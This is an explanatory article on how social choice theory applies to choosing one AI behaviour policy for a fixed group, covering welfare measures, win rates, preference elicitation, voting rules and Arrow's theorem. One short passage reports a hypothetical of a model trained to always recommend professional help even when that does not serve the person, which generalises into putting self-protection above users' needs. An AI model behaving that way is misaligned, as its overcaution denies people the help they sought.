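# Choosing one AI behaviour policy for a fixed group of stakeholders: social choice, welfarism and anonymity

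## What does it mean for a group to choose one AI behaviour policy?

People affected by the same AI system will often disagree about how it should behave. Choosing one behaviour policy for all of them is a problem of social choice, the branch of economics and philosophy that studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The subject goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's work on voting in 1785, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form around 1950. Its application to AI is recent. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment, which means making an AI system act as people want, becomes a social choice problem as soon as the system's decisions affect more than one person.

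Developers already make such choices, mostly without describing them in these terms. In the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses and the developer trains the model towards the responses they tend to favour. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when those people really disagree, the training resolves the disagreement but obscures how. The alternative is to make the choice explicit by naming the group, listing the ways the system could behave, and specifying a rule that picks one of them based on the group's preferences.

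### Policies and single responses

A behaviour policy gives the probability of each possible response to every prompt, including prompts nobody has thought of yet. Halpern and colleagues write this probability as π(y | x), where y is the response and x is the prompt, which may contain the whole conversation so far. For example, a system asked about drug doses might answer fully with probability 0.7, answer in part with probability 0.2 and decline with probability 0.1. The group must choose exactly one policy to deploy from a set of candidate policies.

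A person has a stake in everything an AI system does, so a verdict on one response settles little. Wojtowicz and colleagues give a formula for a person's welfare from a model that chooses between two responses. Let d be how much more the person values the first response than the second (negative if they prefer the second), and let p be the probability that the model gives the first. The person's welfare is the average of d × (p − ½) over all the choices that arise in deployment, so a model that tossed a coin every time would score zero for everyone.

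Suppose a model gives the first response with probability 0.9 to both medical and legal questions, and that for one person d is 4 for medical questions and −2 for legal ones. Each medical question then contributes 1.6 to that person's average, and each legal question contributes −0.8. The average is 0.4 if the two kinds are equally common, and 1.36 if nine in ten questions are medical. It also includes other people's requests, so a person can gain or lose from answers that somebody else receives.

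*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) likewise takes whole policies as the alternatives. In its model, everyone faces the same system in the same environment, and each person prefers the policy that gives them the higher expected return over all the system's actions. The difficulty is the number of alternatives. A deterministic policy picks one action in each state, so ten states with two actions each allow 1,024 policies, and a hundred allow about 10³⁰. The paper uses geometry to handle the full set of policies, but human voters need a shortlist, and whoever draws it up makes part of the decision.

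The group may not be able to avoid all this by choosing responses one at a time. Anthropic reports in *Claude's Constitution* that, on its present understanding, training its model Claude on even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model. It gives the hypothetical example of a model taught to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even where this does the person no good. Such a model might come to behave quite generally as though covering itself mattered more than the user's needs. If Anthropic is right, a group that votes for one response in one situation may get changes elsewhere that nobody voted for.

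A system also receives the same message from many senders whom it cannot tell apart. It treats a question about picking locks the same way whether a locksmith or a burglar sends it, so deciding how to respond to even a single prompt means setting a rule for everyone who sends that prompt.

### Arrow's social state

Social choice theory has long worked with alternatives this all-inclusive. The alternatives in Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* are "social states", each a complete description of how much of each commodity every individual has, how much labour each supplies, what resources go into each kind of production, and how much collective activity there is, from municipal services to statues of famous men. Arrow assumes that every individual can rank all conceivable social states.

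A behaviour policy completely specifies how the assistant responds, but it leaves open what people will ask, what they will do with the answers, and everything in society unconnected to the assistant. Someone who ranks two policies is therefore ranking two uncertain prospects, each of which could lead to many social states.

Arrow lets individuals rank social states by any standard, such as relative income or the equality of everyone's incomes, and this carries over directly to ranking AI policies. He calls the ranking by a person's own consumption the person's "tastes", and the ranking that also includes general standards of equity the person's "values". One user of an assistant may care only about the answers she gets, while another may object to the answers that strangers get. Arrow argues that deciding which preferences are relevant is itself a value judgement, though he grants the intuition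 that some preferences concern things that are none of a person's business. He sees no formal difference between disliking factory smoke on one's own property and disliking the religion of people far away. A group that wants to exclude meddlesome preferences therefore has to say so and defend the exclusion.

### When one policy must serve everybody

A group would not need to choose one policy if each member could have their own system, and for some kinds of behaviour they nearly can. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's public document on intended model behaviour, separates hard rules from defaults. Users and developers cannot override hard rules, most of which are prohibitions, for example on behaviour that could contribute to catastrophic risks. A default is what the model does unless someone asks for something else. Defaults cover matters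 such as tone, depth and format, so two people who disagree about how blunt an assistant should be can each choose their own setting without having to agree.

But all of them share the same arrangement. Someone has to decide which behaviours fall under hard rules and what the defaults are for people who never change a setting. Since the prompt x can include a user's settings, "let each user choose, within these limits" is a single behaviour policy, and people can disagree about the limits. A provider can also use different policies for systems with different purposes. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its mainline, general-access models, and it has some specialised models that do not fully fit the document. This reduces the number of people who must share each policy, but seldom to one.

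Effects on third parties are a harder obstacle to giving each person a separate policy. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of self-driving cars. A faster car suits its occupants, but a slower one uses less energy and does less harm to the environment, which is better for almost everyone else. Baum cites Mersky and Samaras, who found that energy use per mile varies by 13% depending on how developers program the vehicle, a large amount across a global fleet. Letting each owner choose a driving style would resolve the conflict among owners, but not their conflict with other people affected by the pollution. Separate policies remove the conflict only when a response matters to nobody except the person who asked for it.

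### Seven people and one assistant

In an invented example, seven people share one assistant and must choose among three policies. Under P the assistant answers nearly every request, under Q it declines any request with a visible risk, and R is a mixture of the two. The table gives each person's utility from each policy, a number from 0 to 10 for how good that policy is for that person.

| Policy | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Person 6 | Person 7 |
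|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (permissive) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| R (mixed) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Q (cautious) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Persons 1 to 4 rank P first, then R, then Q. Persons 5 and 6 rank R first, then Q, then P. Person 7 ranks Q first, then R, then P.

If each person could have their favourite policy without affecting the others, persons 1 to 4 would get 9, persons 5 and 6 would get 6, and person 7 would get 4. No single policy gives everyone these results. Separate assistants might not help either. If person 7 gets 0 under P because the others use a permissive assistant to dig into person 7's private affairs, giving person 7 a cautious assistant would not stop them.

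A preference profile is the list of all seven rankings. In the standard framework described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), every ranking covers all pairs of alternatives, may contain ties, and is transitive. Transitive means that anyone who ranks P at least as high as R, and R at least as high as Q, also ranks P at least as high as Q. A utility profile lists the numbers instead, so it contains more information. For example, it includes the fact that P is worth 4 points more than R to person 1 and 2 points less than R to person 7. Whether anyone can measure such numbers, or compare them between people, is a separate and difficult question. Alamdari and colleagues warn that doubling one person's numbers can change which policy has the highest total, even though that person's ranking stays the same.

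A collective ranking orders the policies for the group as a whole. The chosen alternative is the policy the group deploys, normally the highest-ranked one available. A group that deploys one policy needs to know only which policy ranks first, but with a full ranking it would already have a replacement if a court later forbade that policy.

Theorists judge the step from profile to result by conditions, and several of them recur throughout the subject.

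- **Weak Pareto:** if everybody strictly prefers one policy to another, so must the group. Had person 7 joined the other six in preferring R to Q, the collective ranking would have had to place R above Q.
- **Pareto indifference:** if everybody is equally well off under two policies, the two are equally good. A fourth policy that gave the seven people exactly the utilities of R would be exactly as good as R.
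- **Anonymity:** it must not matter who holds which preferences. If persons 1 and 7 exchanged rankings while the policies stayed as they are, the collective result would have to stay the same.
- **Neutrality:** it must not matter what a policy's name is. If all seven people exchanged the positions of P and Q in their rankings, P and Q would have to exchange positions in the collective result.

The Pareto conditions do little to narrow the choice. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, so P, Q and R are all Pareto optimal because each is somebody's sole favourite. Anonymity and neutrality are easy to confuse. A rule that keeps the existing policy unless all seven people agree on a change satisfies anonymity but violates neutrality, since it favours one alternative. The reverse is true of a rule that always follows person 1. According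 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow regarded his conditions on collective choice as value judgements, so a group may reasonably ask why it should accept any of them.

Anonymity in this form compares the actual profile with one in which two people have exchanged rankings. There are 13 ways to rank three alternatives if ties are allowed, so the actual profile of the seven people in the example is one of 13⁷, or nearly 63 million, possible profiles.

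### Who belongs to the group

The standard framework takes the people and the alternatives as given, without specifying how the people are chosen. Baum divides the design of any social choice system for AI into three decisions: standing (whose values count), measurement (how to find out what those values are) and aggregation (how to combine them into a single guide for the system). The values found can depend on the method of measurement. An environmentalist who drives fast will seem to want one thing if a car observes her driving and another if it asks her opinion. In the invented case, persons 1 to 7 have standing, measurement has produced the numbers in the table, and the aggregation method has yet to be chosen.

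Baum's main claim is that designers must make these decisions at the outset and cannot leave them to the process. A group could vote on its own membership, but somebody would first have to decide who takes part in that vote. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Baum concludes that "do what society wants" gives an AI developer much less moral justification than it appears to, since society has no single aggregate view until someone has settled all three questions. He concedes that developers who reject social choice and build in their own ethical view face similar questions about whose interests count. His argument is therefore a reason not to treat the group as a neutral starting point, but it gives no particular reason to prefer a developer's own judgement to the group's.

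Fixing the group by listing a system's users leaves out future users and people who are affected by the system but never use it, such as everyone outside the self-driving car in Baum's example. Baum notes that children (about a quarter of humanity is under 15), future generations, animals, and AI systems themselves may also be left out. AI systems could outnumber everyone else because they are easy to copy. Baum suggests proxies for those who cannot report their values. A utility table can then include them, but their utilities are someone else's estimates. Even present users can be included formally but have no direct input in practice, because, as Halpern and colleagues observe, a small subset of evaluators supplies the training data and the model must generalise from them to a much broader population.

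Another difficulty is that the choice of policy can change the group. Suppose that under Q, persons 1 and 2 give up on the assistant and three newcomers, who have no column in the table, start using it. Counting only the original seven ignores the newcomers, while counting whoever uses the assistant afterwards ignores the two who left. The second method also makes a policy look better if it drives away its critics, since a later survey of users would find them more content.

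*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) examines deliberate versions of this. Baum observes that earlier work on social choice for AI mostly takes people's values as fixed, and he lists ways to alter the aggregate by changing who counts, what they value, or who exists. In his extreme case, an actor kills everyone with rival values, and a system built to follow the values of everyone currently alive would then favour the killer's values. Baum argues that ruling this out takes a separate ethical standard, which cannot come from the aggregate because it helps determine the aggregate. In the invented case, a simple standard of this kind is that the same seven people count whichever policy they deploy, and anyone who stops using the assistant still counts, at whatever utility that leaves them.

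## What do people prefer about whole policies, and can it be measured?

The seven-person example gave a utility for every person and policy. Real people rarely have such a number, since nobody can read through a complete behaviour policy. They can more easily judge outcomes, such as a useful answer or a wasted afternoon. A preference over policies can therefore start from preferences over outcomes and an estimate of how often each policy produces each outcome.

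### Adding up situations and actions

Alamdari and colleagues make this combination with the occupancy measure, a standard device in reinforcement learning. For a given policy π, the occupancy d(s, a) is the long-run share of steps at which the system is in situation s and takes action a. Suppose a person attaches a reward R(s, a) to each such pair. Her average reward per step is her total reward divided by the number of steps, and each pair contributes its reward multiplied by its share of the steps. The value of the policy to her is therefore

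J(π) = Σ d(s, a) × R(s, a).

This is the inner product of a list of frequencies, which is the same for everybody, and a list of rewards, which differs from person to person.

In an invented example, an assistant maintains a software system that two colleagues, Ana and Ben, both use. At each request the system is either working or broken, and the assistant makes either a quick change or a careful one. When the system is working, a quick change leaves it broken at the next request with probability 0.4, and a careful change with probability 0.1. When it is broken, either kind of change gets it working again with probability 0.4. Over the long run the system breaks as often as it recovers, so it is broken half the time if the assistant is always quick, and a fifth of the time if the assistant is always careful (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2 × 0.4).

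| Situation and action | Frequency, always quick | Frequency, always careful | Ana's reward | Ben's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working, quick change | 0.5 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Working, careful change | 0 | 0.8 | 7 | 5 |
| Broken, quick change | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Broken, careful change | 0 | 0.2 | 2 | 3 |

The quick policy is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5 to Ana, and the careful policy is worth 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 2 = 6. For Ben, the quick policy is worth 6.5 and the careful policy 4.6. Ana gets 1 point more from a quick change than from a careful one in both situations, but she does better under the careful policy because it keeps the system working more of the time. Anyone who recorded only her immediate reactions to single changes would get her preference between the policies wrong.

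The frequencies also identify the policy, because dividing d(s, a) by the total frequency of situation s gives the probability of action a in that situation, as long as the situation ever occurs. The possible frequency lists form a polytope, a flat-sided shape in many dimensions. In each list, no frequency is negative, the frequencies add up to 1, and the system enters each situation as often as it leaves it. The point halfway between any two policies in this shape is also a policy, and each person's value for it is halfway between their values for those two. For example, Ana would get 5.75 from the policy halfway between quick and careful.

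The formula adds up rewards one step at a time, so it can account for a concern about the past only if the description of the situation includes the past. Including it is possible in principle but multiplies the number of situations.

### The impact vector

Nobody can list every situation and response for a language model, so Wojtowicz and colleagues describe responses by their features. They assume that each person's utility is linear in these features, which means that the utility of a response is a weighted sum of its features. If θₙ is the list of person n's weights and α is the list of feature differences between two responses, the amount by which person n prefers one to the other is the inner product θₙ · α.

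Their formula for a person's welfare, d × (p − ½) averaged over the choices in deployment, then becomes the average of (θₙ · α) × (p − ½). The weights θₙ do not vary from one choice to the next, so they can come outside the average. What remains inside is the impact vector,

ψ = average of α × (p − ½),

and person n's welfare is θₙ · ψ. The vector contains everything about the model that matters to anybody's welfare, and it is the same for all of them.

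In the earlier example of medical and legal questions, let the two features be detail and caution. Suppose the model gives its favoured response with probability 0.9, and that response has 2 more units of detail on medical questions and 2 fewer units of caution on legal ones. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the impact vector is ½ × 0.4 × (2, 0) + ½ × 0.4 × (0, −2) = (0.4, −0.4). A person with weights (2, 1) gets 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, as before. A person with weights (−1, 3), who dislikes detail and cares a lot about caution, gets −1.6.

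As the two probabilities vary, the impact vector ranges over a square that runs from −0.5 to 0.5 in each feature. The corners are models that never randomise. With more kinds of question, the square becomes a shape with more sides, called a zonotope. It is always symmetric around zero, because reversing all of a model's choices reverses everyone's gains and losses. Welfare is a complicated function of the model's internal parameters but a linear function of ψ, so the total is highest at the point furthest in the direction of the group's average weights. Here the average is (0.5, 2) and that point is the corner (0.5, 0.5), where the model gives detailed medical answers and cautious legal ones. The two people then get 1.5 and 1. Wojtowicz and colleagues use the same geometry to construct strategyproof rules, under which nobody gains by misreporting.

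The linearity assumption is less restrictive than it looks, since a designer can add features to represent more complicated tastes. But anything the features omit has no effect on the result. In their test on real preferences over language-model responses, Wojtowicz and colleagues use 15 features to summarise the preferences of 2,387 people, and they do not claim that 15 are enough in practice. They also assume that the mix of questions in deployment is known. In the form given here, the mix does not change with the model, so the impact vector would leave out the reason Ana preferred the careful policy.

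### Rating systems and comparing responses

A group could avoid these constructions by letting everyone use each candidate system for a month and then rate it. The ratings would reflect effects that build up over the month, including habits, trust and the consequences of earlier answers. But the method yields only one number per person for each system, and nobody can tell from that number which behaviour earned the rating.

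Developers mostly collect comparisons of single responses. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that these preferences over particular options determine the model's global behaviour, even though evaluators compare only some of the options and nothing guarantees who judges which ones. Scale is a problem even within one conversation. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a training method by Kong and colleagues that focuses on key segments of a dialogue, because individual turns are too local and whole sessions too coarse.

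Halpern and colleagues use preferences between responses to compare policies. They define the win rate of one policy against another as the probability that a random person prefers the first policy's response to the second's, when both responses are sampled for the same randomly drawn prompt. A policy that wins more than half the time counts as preferred. This definition is reasonable, but the comparisons it uses leave out several things that people care about.

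Consistency over time is one property of a whole policy that people care about. Suppose an assistant grades school essays and is strict or lenient at random. Each grade might look acceptable on its own, but a student who is graded strictly has a complaint about the policy if she learns that a classmate got a lenient grade for a similar essay. Comparing two grades for her own essay would not capture this complaint, because the comparison leaves out the classmate's grade.

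Comparisons of individual replies can also miss effects on people other than the user. A rater comparing two replies to a request for a stranger's home address can see which is more useful to the person asking, but may not think of the stranger. Ratings of whole systems have the same weakness if only users give them, since someone in person 7's position may never use the assistant.

Rare cases are hard for both methods. If a dangerous response comes up once in a thousand requests, a sample of 500 random requests has a 61% chance of containing none, whether the 500 are comparisons in a dataset or one user's month with the system. Someone has to look for such cases deliberately. A win rate would give them too little weight even if the sample were complete. A policy that is 1 point better on 99% of prompts and 200 points worse on the remaining 1% wins 99% of comparisons, but its average score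 is about 1 point lower.

### Why win rates do not reveal total welfare

The last example goes wrong because a comparison records which response a person prefers but not by how much. Counting votes across people loses the same information. In the seven-person example, P beats R by four votes to three. Persons 1 to 4 each gain 4 points from P and the other three each lose 2, so P's total is 10 points higher than R's. If the other three each lost 6 points instead, the vote would still be four to three, but P's total would be 2 points lower than R's.

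People with weak preferences answer less consistently, so noise in the answers can give some information about preference strength, but it barely distinguishes strong preferences from even stronger ones. Standard methods assume a link function F, which turns the utility difference t between two responses into the probability that a person chooses the better one. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, F is the logistic curve 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). This curve is nearly flat at the ends, so preferences of 6 and 12 points produce almost the same answers.

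Two populations can have the same win rate for response A over response B but differ in whether A raises average utility. In one, everybody prefers A by 0.345 points, so each person chooses A with probability 0.585. In the other, 80% prefer A by 1 point and choose it with probability 0.731, while 20% prefer B by 6 points and choose A with probability 0.002. A's overall win rate is 0.585 in both, but choosing A raises average utility by 0.345 in the first population and lowers it by 0.4 in the second. More data would not reveal this difference, because the win rates are the same however many people answer.

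The problem disappears if the link F is linear. If F were ½ + t/20, for example, the average win rate would be ½ plus a twentieth of the average difference, which gives 51.7% for one population and 48% for the other. Halpern and colleagues state that, in general, win rates alone cannot reliably identify the response with the highest total welfare unless F is linear, even with a single prompt and two responses. The worst-case welfare loss, called distortion, depends on the rule that turns the comparisons into a policy.

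### What richer questions add

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless proves that one comparison per person is enough to find the option with the highest total welfare. The proof assumes that utilities are linear in known features and that each person's weights on those features form a vector of length 1.

Each question then corresponds to a direction, the difference in features between two responses, and a person says yes if her arrow is within 90 degrees of that direction. With two features and question directions spread evenly around a circle, she says yes to the half of the circle centred on her arrow. If we average the directions she accepts, counting each refusal as zero, we get her arrow shrunk by a factor of about 0.32. If we instead ask each person in a large population one random question, the same calculation gives the population's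 average arrow, shrunk by the same factor, and that average determines the total welfare of every option.

This does not conflict with the impossibility result, because giving all the arrows the same length assumes that everyone's preferences are equally strong, and win rates can't show whether they are. If one person cares six times as much as another about the same features, both give the same answers and the method counts them equally. The method also requires the developer to be able to produce a pair of responses that differ in any desired direction, which is hard to do with real text.

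Asking each person for one comparison still doesn't show the pattern of disagreement. If half the population wants the exact opposite of the other half, every question splits evenly, whatever they disagree about. Ge and colleagues show that two comparisons per person reveal the pattern, because they show which answers go together. Under the same assumptions, two comparisons are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, and so is a single question about whether a person strongly prefers one response. A group could then choose a policy by a standard that penalises inequality, which it couldn't do using the average alone.

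Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove that best-of-three choices can recover correlations between people's tastes for different responses, and that pairwise comparisons cannot, however many there are. The choices still leave undetermined the common scale of the utilities and any amount added equally to all of one person's utilities. For example, suppose that two of three responses are near copies and that people split evenly on every pair. If tastes for the three are independent, each response is chosen as the best of the three a third of the time. If people who like one copy also like the other, the third response is chosen half the time and each copy a quarter of the time.

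Their proof assumes that utilities follow a normal distribution. Because that distribution is symmetric, the majority's choice always has the higher average utility too, and so the higher total welfare. The assumption therefore excludes the hardest case, the population in which 20% strongly preferred B.

Response times come closer to measuring the intensity of preferences. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person decides once the evidence for one option reaches a threshold, and evidence builds up faster when the preference is stronger. If the threshold is set to match the logistic link above, people with a difference of 6 points take, on average, a little over a third as long to decide as people with a difference of 1 point. The 20% who strongly prefer B would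 therefore stand out by deciding faster. Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time such that the weighted average of choices converges on the average utility difference, even if each person is anonymous and answers only once.

The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold, so a person who is merely cautious would seem to have weak preferences. Echenique and colleagues tested it on simulated data and on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. On the real choices, it came slightly closer to the target than the usual method, with a cosine similarity of about 0.998 against 0.993 to 0.994, where 1 is a perfect match of direction. They did not test it on comparisons of language-model responses, where reading two long answers may take up much of the time.

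### Are preferences the right thing to measure?

All these methods assume that people have preferences worth measuring. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler and colleagues (2024) asked people the same questions over several sessions about who should receive a kidney, and some of their answers to controversial cases changed. If answers vary from day to day, a single survey may record only how people felt that day.

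This kind of instability can be measured. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that an even split in anonymous forced choices could come from a population where everybody is unsure, one with two firmly opposed halves, or one where nobody has a preference and all pick at random. Asking the same person twice separates firm disagreement from noise. Suppose two different people disagree half the time. If one person contradicts her own earlier answer only 10% of the time, most of the disagreement is lasting, but if she also contradicts it half the time, none of it is. Letting people decline to choose shows how many have no preference. These results rest on proofs and simulated data, and they assume that a person's repeated answers are independent apart from her stable views. Someone who remembers her earlier answer and sticks to it would look more settled than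 she is.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that even perfectly stable preferences fail to capture the content of people's values, and that some values may have no common scale. A person might reliably choose flattering answers and still think that an assistant should not flatter. The researchers propose that the people affected negotiate and agree on normative standards suited to an AI system's social role, and that the system follow those standards instead of preferences.

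This is a good reason not to treat every click as a statement of values, and Saravanan and colleagues also do not claim that all lasting disagreement deserves respect. It is less clearly a reason to give up aggregation, because people who negotiate standards for an assistant will disagree about those too. Halpern and colleagues note that a written constitution for an AI system is itself the product of aggregating preferences over principles. In Arrow's framework, a person's ranking of policies can express her considered values, so the objection is mainly about how to elicit that ranking. It supports asking people for reflective judgements about policies, perhaps after discussion, and not only for quick reactions to responses.

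Values without a common scale are harder to accommodate. A person who finds one policy more honest and another kinder may be unable to rank them, which is different from finding them equally good. A survey can record this by letting her abstain, but the standard framework requires a complete ranking from everyone, so a group that uses it must either press her for an answer or leave her judgement out.

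## What can a vote over whole policies settle?

Once a group has a complete ranking from every member, it can vote, but the winner may depend on the voting rule. In the seven-person example, persons 1 to 4 rank the policies P, R, Q; persons 5 and 6 rank them R, Q, P; and person 7 ranks them Q, R, P.

Majority voting compares two policies at a time. P beats both R and Q by four votes to three, so P is the Condorcet winner, the alternative that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. The Borda count gives a policy one point for each policy that a voter ranks below it. P gets 2 points from each of four people, for a total of 8. R gets 1 point from each of those four, 2 from each of persons 5 and 6, and 1 from person 7, for a total of 9. Q gets 4, so R wins under the Borda count.

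In approval voting, each person approves as many policies as she likes, and the policy with the most approvals wins. A ranking doesn't show which policies a person would approve, so this rule also needs a threshold. If everyone approves the policies worth at least 5 to them, R wins with six approvals. If the threshold is 4, everyone approves Q, and Q wins. If it is 6, P wins.

| Rule | P | R | Q | Winner |
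|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes won, out of two | 2 | 1 | 0 | P |
| Borda count | 8 | 9 | 4 | R |
| Approval, threshold 4 | 6 | 6 | 7 | Q |
| Approval, threshold 5 | 4 | 6 | 2 | R |
| Approval, threshold 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | P |

### What each rule favours

If a group deploys the Condorcet winner, there is no other policy on the list that a majority would rather have. This is a good reason to choose it if a majority could reopen the decision later, or if nobody can tell whose stakes are higher. But majority votes don't measure how much each person stands to gain or lose.

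The Borda count favours policies that most people place fairly high. Nobody ranks R last, while three people rank P last. Halpern and colleagues say the count rewards broad acceptability, and report the classic criticism that it favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Blandness may be worth accepting in a policy that everybody has to live with.

A more serious problem is that the Borda count's result depends on which other policies are on the list. Suppose somebody adds P′, a slightly worse copy of P that everyone ranks just below it. P's score rises to 15 and R's only to 12, so P now wins. Whoever draws up the shortlist can therefore change the result by adding a policy that nobody prefers to P. Voters can also change the result by misreporting their rankings. With the original list, if persons 1 and 2 pretend to rank R last, R's score falls from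 9 to 7 and P wins with 8. The Borda count is therefore easiest to defend when the shortlist comes from someone with no stake in the result and the voters have little reason to misreport.

Approval voting works best if "approve" means the same thing to everyone, such as "I could live with this policy". The winner is then the policy that the most people can live with. If people choose their own thresholds, the result partly reflects how demanding each of them is. The group should agree on the wording before anyone can predict the votes, because each of the three policies wins at some threshold.

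### Majority cycles and lotteries

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose persons 4 and 7 change their rankings to Q first, then P, then R. P now beats R by five votes to two, R beats Q by five to two, and Q beats P by four to three. This is a majority cycle, so whichever policy the group deploys, a majority would prefer one of the others.

One response is to choose by lottery. A maximal lottery, which Alamdari and colleagues credit to Peter Fishburn, is a set of probabilities that no other mix beats in expected majority margin. The margins here are 3 for P over R, 3 for R over Q, and 1 for Q over P. Let p, r and q be the probabilities of P, R and Q. The lottery must not lose on average to any single policy, which gives three conditions:

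- against P, q − 3r must be at least 0;
- against R, 3p − 3q must be at least 0;
- against Q, 3r − p must be at least 0.

So q ≥ 3r ≥ p ≥ q, which is possible only if p, q and 3r are equal. The maximal lottery therefore assigns probability 3/7 to each of P and Q and 1/7 to R.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery chooses it with certainty, so it would choose P under the group's original preferences. The method extends majority voting to cases where majority preferences form a cycle, without favouring any person or policy by name. Like majority voting, it does not account for how strongly people prefer one policy to another.

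The group could run the lottery once and deploy the policy that is drawn. Everyone would then live under an ordinary, consistent policy. But a majority would still prefer another policy after the draw, so the members would have to agree in advance not to demand a second draw.

Alternatively, the assistant could make a new draw at every request. This spreads the three policies across everyone's use, but it creates the inconsistency that the student with the strictly graded essay complained about. It also weakens any protection Q offers, because someone the assistant refuses can ask again, and after three attempts there is an 81% chance that P has governed at least one answer.

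Mixing also changes the long-run effects. In the software example, choosing between the quick and careful policies with a single coin toss is worth 5.75 to Ana on average. Tossing the coin at every request is worth 5.58 to her, because the system would then be broken 38% of the time, compared with an average of 35% under the single toss. An assistant could mix responses and still give Ana 5.75, but only by making quick changes 38% of the time when the system was working and 71% when it was broken. A policy that mixes responses is another candidate, and people might not rank it where the lottery's probabilities suggest.

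### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule for combining rankings could avoid these difficulties. His theorem is a multi-profile result, meaning it concerns a rule's results across many possible preference profiles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the theorem's five conditions as follows.

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible preference profile.
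- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: the group follows any unanimous strict preference.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the group's ranking follows in every profile.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two policies depends only on how each person ranks those two. If everyone's ranking of P and R is the same in two profiles, the group's ranking of P and R must be the same in both.

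Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all five conditions if there are more than two alternatives and a finite number of people. Majority voting fails the second because it can produce cycles. The Borda count fails the fifth. If persons 5 and 6 in the original example moved Q from second place to last, P would have 10 points and R would still have 9, so P would overtake R even though nobody had changed how they rank P against R.

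A standard proof uses the idea of a decisive group. For any two policies, if all members of such a group prefer one to the other, that policy ranks higher in the result. The proof has two steps.

The first step shows that a group with power over one pair has power over every pair. Suppose a group gets P ranked above R even though everyone else prefers R to P. Now imagine that its members rank P, then R, then Q, while everyone else ranks R above both P and Q. The collective ranking puts P above R by assumption, and R above Q because everybody agrees on that, so it must put P above Q. The argument doesn't depend on how the outsiders rank P against Q, so by independence the group gets P ranked above Q whatever the outsiders prefer. Similar arguments cover the other pairs.

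The second step shows that any decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller one. Take the cycle above and suppose that persons 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 are decisive together. They all prefer R to Q, so the collective ranking puts R above Q. If it also puts P above Q, persons 1 to 3 are decisive by the first step, because everyone else prefers Q to P. If it doesn't, Q ranks at least as high as P, so R ranks above P. Only persons 5 and 6 prefer R to P, so they are decisive by the same step. The whole group of seven is decisive by weak Pareto, and repeating the second step shrinks the decisive group to one member, who is a dictator.

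The theorem shows that no rule meets all five conditions for every possible set of preferences. It does not show that every vote goes wrong. Arrow had in mind a group that must choose its rule before it knows its members' preferences, and a developer who announces a voting rule before running a survey is in that position. Single-profile versions of the theorem address whether anything similar holds for a group that has only its members' actual preferences to consider.

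Independence is probably the easiest condition to give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Gerry Mackie's objection that the condition excludes information about alternatives that are relevant in the ordinary sense. In the 2000 United States presidential election, it would make the ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush independent of what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. Similarly, persons 5 and 6 place Q between R and P, which may be weak evidence that they care a good deal about getting R instead of P. The main counterargument is that rules that use such information, such as the Borda count, give voters more opportunities to misreport.

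There is another way out if some profiles never occur. Preferences are single-peaked if the policies lie on a common scale and each person likes them less the further they are from her favourite in either direction. In 1948 Duncan Black showed that if an odd number of voters have such preferences, majority voting always gives a ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top. The seven people's original preferences are single-peaked on the scale from cautious to permissive. Four of them like P best and three like Q or R best, so the median favourite is P. The cycle appeared only when persons 4 and 7 came to prefer both extremes to the compromise.

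The Stanford Encyclopedia cites empirical evidence, from List and colleagues in 2013, that deliberation sometimes brings preferences closer to this pattern. That gives a group a reason to talk before it votes. But behaviour policies also differ in honesty, privacy, tone and much else, so the group may not share a single scale for comparing them.

### May's theorem for two policies

When there are only two policies, Arrow's theorem does not apply, and majority voting has an unusually strong justification. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that is anonymous, neutral and positively responsive. Positive responsiveness means that if a policy wins or ties and then gains support, it wins outright.

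Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, also gives a version for an odd number of voters with strict preferences, where majority voting is the only anonymous, neutral rule that always produces a single winner and never makes a policy lose because it gained support. Suppose a rule chose R over P when three people prefer R and four prefer P. Anonymity and neutrality would then require it to choose whichever policy had three supporters, whoever they were. If one of P's supporters switched to R, P would have three supporters and the rule would choose it, so R would lose because it gained support.

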